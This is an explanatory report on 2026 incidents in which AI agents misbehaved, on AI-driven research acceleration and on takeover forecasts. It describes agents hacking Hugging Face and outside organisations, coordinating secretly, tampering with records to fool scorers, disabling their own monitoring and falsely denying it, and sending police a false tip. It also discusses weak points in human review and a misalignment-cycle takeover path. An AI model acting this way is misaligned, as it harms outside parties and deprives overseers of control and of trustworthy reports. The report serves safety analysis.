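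The investigators think most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly wanted to learn how to fool an automated scorer, whereas OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task without breaking into the program. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer actually checked only the code, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier.

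The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though they did not check the results carefully. The AI classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 as more broadly interested in acquiring login details or shared infrastructure. This last interest resembles the power-seeking that a takeover would need, because such resources are useful for almost any goal. But the agents did not try very hard to keep their access. When Hugging Face cancelled it, some of those still running looked briefly for another way in, then waited or reported the problem to the board.

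The agents also cooperated. One passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. While it was active, the newer agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board. It appointed recruiters to find agents that were nearly out of time and persuade them to run risky experiments for the group. Several agents ruined their own chances of success by running these experiments. One agent with a large remaining budget decided that the sacrifice was rational because its own attempt was probably worthless anyway.

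Patel had doubted that separate AI systems would join the same revolt, and Mallen had expected a system that wanted only a high score to report others if it would be rewarded for doing so. At Hugging Face, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly took part. Only three to six agents in the whole set of transcripts considered alerting a person, and none did. However, nobody had offered them a reward for reporting, and some saw no easy way to do it. They also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. About 95% were copies of one model, they were all taking the same test, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together on some other tasks. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

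The agents also worked hard to conceal their actions. At least a fifth showed clear interest in altering their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the record misrepresent what it had done, though only in small and fairly obvious tests. The agents wanted to deceive a scorer they imagined, and they also tried to get past automated security checks. They seldom reasoned about hiding anything from people. But investigators later read the same altered records, so a method developed to fool a scorer could also fool a human reviewer.

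Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but such concerns rarely stopped agents from joining it. A few refused to take part. One agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after another vetoed it as manipulative.

The three investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. Sol made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though they stated that they had marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. They examined events only up to July 13, so they did not study most of the agents' return to OpenAI's network.

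### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on July 30 that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model hacks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had left the exercise connected to the internet.

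In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four cases, Claude was following instructions that described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access. The models were trying to finish the exercise and did not have to escape from anything.

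The agents' mistakes are still relevant to loss of control, because an AI that wrongly believes it is in a simulation could do serious damage without wanting power. Anthropic concluded that Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Developers cannot remove this risk simply by making tests more realistic, since a model that has seen many realistic tests has more reason to mistake the real world for another test.

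Anthropic notified the organisations affected and gave METR access to its records for an independent investigation. It also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic check that blocks attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

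In early August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Mythos 5, had hacked without permission during its cybersecurity tests. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the institute was building a monitor to block malicious agents as they act and controls on when agents can use the internet. Pistillo and colleagues also cite press reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies and that a Meta model hacked another. The reported incidents involve models from four companies, so the problem evidently isn't limited to one company's training methods or one badly designed test.

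### Government websites and safety monitors

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour unrelated to hacking tests. Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that was restricted or cost money, and got around limits on its tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and rated the cases as much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

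In the best-known case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about the murder. It submitted a form saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The model had nothing to gain from misleading the police and was completing a pointless exercise without regard for the people who might read the result.

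Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude looked for a way around an obstacle when it should have stopped. A Korean summary of its findings, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that clearer instructions might have prevented some of them. But people give AI vague instructions every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and automatic filters. It turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour.

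In a more serious case in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the agent had done lasting damage, the government would have lost about three months in which to limit it.

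On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring. Both had taken routine instructions as permission to do so, and one then denied what it had done. According to ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

These two cases are more worrying than the harm they did would suggest, because a takeover that begins inside a company would probably require AI systems to disable or deceive its monitors. The false denial also misled people directly, which the Hugging Face agents seldom tried to do. But AI agents often misreport their work, and denying something afterward is weaker evidence of scheming than planning from the start to hide it.

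### How quickly people regained control

People eventually stopped the behaviour in these incidents, but they often discovered it late:

| Incident | Time before people found out |
|---|---|
| First note between OpenAI agents | About two weeks for one team, 68 days for the alert that exposed the full activity |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | About two days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI |
| Claude's earliest break-in | About seven months |
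| False tip to the police | About two months |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | About three months for the Australian government |
| OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot | 18 minutes |

The last case, which Pistillo and colleagues take from OpenAI's published reports, shows how much monitoring can help. An automatic monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. But the company did not end the run until two and a half hours after that, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. Staff would take much longer if thousands of alerts arrived at once.

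OpenAI had similar monitors before July but did not run them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke in. People review very little of what agents do, so most oversight now comes from such monitors.

Luck also helped limit the attack on Hugging Face in July. Most of the agents leading it stopped at about the same time early on July 12, a week before OpenAI knew what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. The agents had not planned for this and could not prevent it. OpenAI was also able to stop the remaining tests once it understood the problem, so the incident never came close to a strict loss of control. The actual damage was modest, and the incident qualifies as a bounded loss of control mainly because of what agents with that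 much access could have done.

### What earlier experiments had found

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it was meant to, covered the whole property and would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote and then combined the ratings into a verdict on each property:

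| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception, reward hacking, persuasion, self-preservation, agency, learning the wrong goal | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

The review rated loss of control as "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. Deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, but it was often unclear whether a model was pursuing a goal or imitating a pattern suggested by an artificial prompt. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world, and researchers may have no responsible way to run realistic experiments on the most dangerous properties.

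The review covered AI systems only up to mid-2025, so it did not consider the 2026 incidents. These incidents partly fill the gap it identified, because they happened on real systems and nobody designed them to produce a striking result. They greatly strengthen the evidence for reward hacking. They also weaken the case against situational awareness, since the Hugging Face agents reasoned at length, though incorrectly, about how OpenAI would score them. The evidence on self-preservation is mixed, because individual agents were willing to end their own runs but took care to preserve what the group had learned. A takeover could depend on agents preserving the group's knowledge even if they did not try to preserve themselves.

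Incidents are less useful for estimating how often such behaviour occurs. Four break-ins among 481 million transcripts suggest that severe cases are very rare at Anthropic, but most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. OpenAI's tests were biased towards finding such behaviour, because they gave persistent models impossible tasks and fewer safeguards than usual.

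### Short-sighted cheating or early signs of takeover

The reassuring interpretation is that the agents cheated on badly designed tests and would have stopped once they had a passing score. They looked for a scorer that did not exist, got in one another's way and lost their access as soon as someone revoked it. OpenAI found that giving its agents the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise its systems. If this interpretation is right, better monitoring and tasks that agents can complete would remove most of the danger.

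However, training partly caused the behaviour. Over one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this. Secret communication between agents also increased. Rebuilding the software service in July removed the message board but not the agents' tendency to create one. The hundredfold improvement is also less reassuring than it sounds, because AI companies use the most capable agents internally before customers can, and the safeguards were missing from that internal use.

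The more worrying interpretation could hold even if the agents did not want power for its own sake. Some of them stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to gather access and information for the group. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". A future group that worked in the same way, but had a longer-term aim and tried to deceive people instead of a scorer, might try to keep hidden access to the company's systems.

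How agents behave after the fixes will help decide between these interpretations. If agents learn to give up on impossible tasks and ask for help, cheating should become rarer even where nobody is watching. If they learn only which cheats people can detect, as Greenblatt fears, the remaining cases should be better hidden and more often aimed at human reviewers. The two cases of weakened monitoring are an early sign of the second outcome, but they are unexplained and too few to establish a trend.

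The incidents show that AI systems can coordinate, gain access they were not given and tamper with records before they can automate research. In July, the agents could not keep control once people noticed them. If their behaviour was only short-sighted cheating, the yearly risk of takeover could stay close to zero until AI does much more of the research. But the risk could begin to rise as soon as agents can keep what they take, if the behaviour reflects a more general drive.

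## How far AI runs research at Anthropic and what that allows

OpenAI's agents lost their access to Hugging Face once people noticed them. Whether people notice in time depends on how much of an AI company's work they still do or check. Anthropic, a leading AI company, covers both for its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its AI, Claude, now writes nearly all of the company's code, but people still direct the research, so Anthropic is only part-way to full automation.

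### What Claude does and what people still do

Anthropic grades its research work on a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level it calls "AI collaborates", Claude does large pieces of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At the next level, "AI leads", a person makes a high-level request and Claude does most of the task from start to finish. People supervise, correct it and approve the results. Pistillo and colleagues collected the company's main figures in their report for Apollo Research:

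| Measure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | More than 90% |
| Research work at "AI collaborates" or above | More than 90% |
| Research work that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Agents doing research and engineering at any one time | About 30,000 in August |
| Transcripts of agents' work that AI monitors flag each week | About 100,000 |
| Flagged transcripts that people read each week | About 50 |

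Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the research that Anthropic measured. Anthropic would almost certainly fail Cotra's test for full automation, because if it dismissed its technical staff, nobody would be left to direct the three-quarters of the work that Claude does not lead.

The 26% figure is a better measure of automation than the share of code, because a company can automate all its coding and still have people choose every experiment. But 26% is too little to transform the pace of research, because even if Claude did that part instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast if the rest took as long as before. Any larger speedup has to come from Claude helping with work that people still lead.

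The rise from under 1% took six months, but two measurements are too few to predict where it will end. If the share grew by another 25 percentage points every half-year, it would reach 100% in early 2028. If instead the odds that Claude leads a piece of work kept multiplying by the same factor as between February and August, the share would pass 90% by February 2027. Either trend could also stall at the tasks that need research taste.

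Some projects are much more automated than the average. In one, agents designed every experiment, and people did little except set the direction. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI could already lead every task in one line of research without a company-wide figure showing it. Anthropic also has a strong reason to involve people less, because Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for someone to respond and would finish in about a fifth of the time without those waits.

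### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how this affects the pace of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

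METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its researchers would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

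The newer internal models do not fit the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could reach that view. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably contributed substantially in late 2025. The pace is now 1.9 times the old one, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. This matches the figure behind the AI Futures Project's November forecast.

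AI contributes to research at Anthropic mainly by helping people. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

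Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether important findings depended on it. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way. Pistillo and colleagues add that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that this check was dropped midway through the assessment.

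It is much easier for the public to examine the evidence that Anthropic sped up than the evidence that AI caused the speedup. The cause matters more for the risk of takeover, since a company that progresses faster because it has more chips has not necessarily given its AI systems more control over the research.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from more computing power or other resources. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, concluded from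 it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic took longer to reach that view. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that the argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Another was that the report relied on a staff survey with few respondents and questions too coarse to reveal much about risk.

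In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was defensible, but most readers would have assumed that the speed-up was not yet close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

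In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on November 10 it said that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, the statement does not confirm METR's estimate. The threshold measures only speed, so a company can reach it while people still direct most of the research.

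### Whether AI can account for the doubling

Cotra used METR's result to estimate how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers. Capabilities grow through better software and more training compute. If software used to supply half of that growth, it would have to advance three times as fast to double the overall growth rate while compute stays on its old trend. If software used to supply two-thirds, it would have to advance two and a half times as fast.

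Better software in turn requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, which gives

*s* = √(*l* · *c*)

where *s* is the speed of software progress relative to its old trend, *l* is how many times faster AI makes the researchers, and *c* is experimental compute relative to its old trend. Cotra allowed for uncertainty by taking *s* to be between 2 and 3. If *c* is 1, then *l* must be between 4 and 9. Cotra raised the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further gain takes more work. This is close to what Anthropic's own staff reported. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, they put AI's effect on their speed at about 12 times.

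Other estimates of the labour needed to double progress differ widely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that researchers working five times faster would be enough, and thought that the AI Futures Project's model would require about eight times. Anthropic had earlier estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40x. Because these guesses range from 5 to 40, the staff's figure of 12 could imply much more than a doubling or much less.

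Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later doubted that AI explained most of the acceleration. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not experimental compute. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to let them run more experiments, so Anthropic has probably increased its experimental compute faster than usual. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute would raise overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI. In Cotra's formula, the same doubling would halve the labour speed-up that the result requires, from 4–9 to 2–4.5.

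If Anthropic added the compute because AI had made it worthwhile, AI would still be part of the cause of the speed-up. But a speed-up that depends on ever more chips cannot reinforce itself as easily as one that comes from AI labour alone.

Tadepalli also finds the staff's estimates hard to believe. If AI made every researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should be willing to dismiss 98% of its researchers, or give up 91% of its experimental compute, to keep its best models. The 98% figure assumes that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so a team working seven times faster would produce as much as one 49 times its size. A company willing to make that trade would be close to AI research parity, which would be surprising at Anthropic, where Claude leads only a quarter of the work.

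When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a trade of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Under the same assumption, losing 40% of a team slows it by a factor of 1/√0.6, or about 1.3. In Greenblatt's model, a labour speed-up of that size makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

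That is far below the 1.7 that METR's figures imply for Anthropic. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since they come from different companies and OpenAI's question leaves out what AI already contributed by the time of GPT-5.2. But METR also measured acceleration since late 2025, so the starting date explains little of the difference. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be only a little higher than the survey implies.

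Google DeepMind's recent results give Tadepalli another reason to doubt that AI is already driving most of the progress in AI research. If it were, a company with weaker AI should have found it harder to catch up. Some observers had stopped counting DeepMind among the leading companies because they expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, but its Gemini 4 models then came close to its rivals' on benchmarks. However, DeepMind could have closed the gap with more computing power or with methods that others had discovered, and Tadepalli accepts that its unreleased models may still be behind.

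Anthropic has probably sped up, and AI is probably an important reason, but the size of AI's contribution is much less certain than METR's 80% figure suggests to readers who cannot see the evidence behind it.

### How well agents do research on their own

Helping a researcher is much easier than replacing one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

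| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, so these agents were not short of computing power.

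Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and agents would probably do worse on the rest. Long projects are harder still. If a project needed five two-to-four-hour tasks in a row and any failure ruined it, agents that succeed at 46% of such tasks would complete about 2% of such projects. In practice, agents can try again and people catch many of the failures, so agents can be very useful to a company that still needs its staff.

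OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same post, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The October success rates show how much supervision such an intern still needs.

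The best results come from tasks with a clear score. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a small pilot of a new method, and participants could measure their progress exactly by the program's running time.

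Agents have done much worse when they have to come up with the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that asks agents to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the method before, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, and neither fully solved the task.

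The test is strong evidence that the models could not replace a good researcher in October, but it probably understates how well they compare with an average one. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and many capable people given the same budget would also have failed to find anything as good. The test also covers only one invention and only models that companies had already released.

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the pattern fits what Toner and colleagues' levels of difficulty would predict, which is that AI will automate engineering well before ideas and judgement.

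Agents also fall short on ordinary professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. A high score on an index like AECI therefore does not guarantee that a model can do the job, which is another reason to be cautious about METR's estimate.

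### Why handoff could be dangerous before AI is ready

A company can hand over work, review and decisions to AI agents before those agents match its staff. Pistillo and colleagues argue that humans could lose control this way before full automation. The handoff is complete when agents develop their successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorisation. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect this in 2027 or 2028.

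Under Amdahl's law, each step in handing research over to AI can be more tempting than the last because it adds more speed. If AI does its part of a project almost instantly and people's part takes a fifth of the project's original time, the project runs five times as fast as before. Cutting people's part to a tenth makes it 10 times as fast, and cutting it to a twentieth makes it 20 times as fast. A company that keeps its people involved therefore gives up more speed as its AI improves, and it may fear that a rival won't keep its own people involved.

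AI already does much of the transcript review at Anthropic. Its monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, and the 100,000 weekly flags imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read about one in every one to two million. This ratio is less alarming given that AI first filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, most of which are presumably harmless. But Anthropic has not extensively tested the summaries or the human review, and its figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

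Small weaknesses at each stage can add up. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of serious cases, the filter passes on 90% of those, and the reviewer recognises 90% of the cases that arrive. People would catch about 73% of serious cases. Real monitors could also share blind spots with the agents they watch, since the same company may have trained both in similar ways. A sudden incident could overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 urgent flags would take nearly two years to read, though a company would surely work faster in an emergency.

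Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airports already test their security staff this way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. AI companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors, but none has published such a test of its human reviewers.

People still make most decisions. They approve the results of work that Claude leads, and according to the body of the Apollo report, important decisions to go ahead or stop are still under human control. The report's summary is therefore wrong to infer from Claude's 26% share that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions.

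However, human approval may be a weak check if people rely on AI to set out the options. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. The agent's influence is hard to judge without knowing how often they would have chosen that option anyway. Anthropic is considering a rule that would require human approval for certain decisions but has not specified which ones.

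### The misalignment cycle

The most serious danger in the Apollo report is a "misalignment cycle". A company unknowingly gives part of its research to a misaligned agent. The agent influences how the company trains the next model, or undermines the tests that would reveal a problem. The next model inherits the misalignment, is more capable, and does more of the research. The company may not find out, because its staff understand less of the work with each generation.

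Some of the conditions for such a cycle already exist. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. METR found in a risk report that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments. Anthropic warns, in a passage quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that misalignment could compound as models build their successors.

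These findings do not show that a cycle has begun. An agent that cannot make a major contribution to training on its own would also struggle to give its successor a particular goal. People can still change the training data or go back to an earlier model. As the previous incidents showed, today's agents mostly misbehave to finish a task rather than to shape their successors.

But spoiling research is easier than doing it well. An agent that achieves 15% of a human inventor's gain could still write a misleading safety report, or make a mistake in a test that nobody checks. The agents in Epoch AI's test exaggerated their results without any apparent long-term aim. If a company relied on such reports to judge a new model's safety, it could put a misaligned system in charge of more research even though no AI had planned it. The tests of research ability therefore give some reassurance about deliberate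 takeover plans, but much less about companies carelessly handing research over to AI.

Full automation of AI research might also not bring a takeover as close as many forecasters assume. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings are evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research, not about how soon a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would lead to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). AI might first need data from other fields, as some of the Georgetown participants expected. METR did not study the step from SAR to TED-AI, so its findings give people who expected that step to be slow no reason to change their minds.

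A limit of this kind would make a takeover harder, but it would not prevent a misalignment cycle inside the company. The agents would need only AI research skills to influence their successors, and those are the skills the company is working hardest to give them.

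## Christiano's forecast of a takeover within one to three years

Paul Christiano thinks that automating AI research could, within a year, produce AI that beats people at everything else, and that people might lose control along the way. Tadepalli doubts that it would happen quickly. Christiano made his forecast at the Hinton Lectures, on three consecutive nights in Toronto in November 2026, and in an interview with Patel the following week. The takeover he describes happens during an intelligence explosion, when AI already does most or all of the research at the company where it starts. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, but he told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen.

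### The numbers and their conditions

Christiano's estimates cover different events and rest on different assumptions:

| Event | Period | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One year | About one in three | Nobody slows development |
| Takeover | One year | About 10% | None |
| Takeover | One year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
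| Takeover | Three years | About 50% | Development continues as fast as possible |

Christiano described the second estimate as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", so it is only a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that is much better than people at almost everything, which is at least as capable as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the condition on the three-year estimate as AI companies failing to take "proactive steps", but in the lecture that Wells quotes, the condition was about speed. The two differ because a company could take many safety measures without slowing down. Christiano hopes the real risk is lower because governments might intervene, though he still called it "exceptionally high".

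The estimates are reasonably consistent. Even odds of takeover within three years would mean a constant risk of about 21% a year, since 1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.21. Christiano also said that much of the risk comes later, so the first-year risk at full speed should be below 21%, and he told Patel that it was well above 10%. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, and half of those cases end in takeover within that same year, the risk is about 17%.

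The figure of one half is only an illustration, but Christiano is pessimistic about alignment. He thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will solve alignment themselves during the intelligence explosion.

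### What changed his mind

In a 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano gave very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. The 2030 figure averages two or three per cent a year. His current estimate for the coming year is more than ten times that, though the two estimates may refer to slightly different milestones.

Christiano's views had already changed considerably by September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk that people would irreversibly lose control "in the very near term". OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano was extremely uncertain, and thought full automation could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

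Christiano then became more worried, citing hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). In the second lecture, he argued that October's advances in mathematics surpassed those of the previous decade. He called them an "extremely alarming warning shot" and asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning, as Scott reported in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

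Machine learning resembles mathematics in some ways, but Christiano acknowledged that it is "messier" and depends more on computing power. An AI can check a proof by reasoning, whereas it usually has to train a model to test a training method. However, companies are investing far more in automating AI research than they ever put into mathematics.

Epoch AI's test in October suggests that the surge had not yet reached machine learning, since neither of the models that had to invent a new training method came up with one nearly as good as the human method. But this is only slightly reassuring if a field can change as quickly as mathematics did. Christiano sees no evidence that AI progress will slow within four years, and he thinks another ten years of progress is reasonably likely.

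### How the takeover would unfold

The scenario begins inside one company, where agents do more and more of the AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano calling this his main worry for the very short term, because automation rapidly increases both the amount and the quality of research labour. In October, Christiano also predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, which would force them to rely on AI to measure and review other AI.

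The agents then gain effective control of the company. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, compares this step to a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of its research computers in July but lost it after staff noticed. The agents in Christiano's scenario are far more capable and keep control. He doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough to detect such a problem and respond in time.

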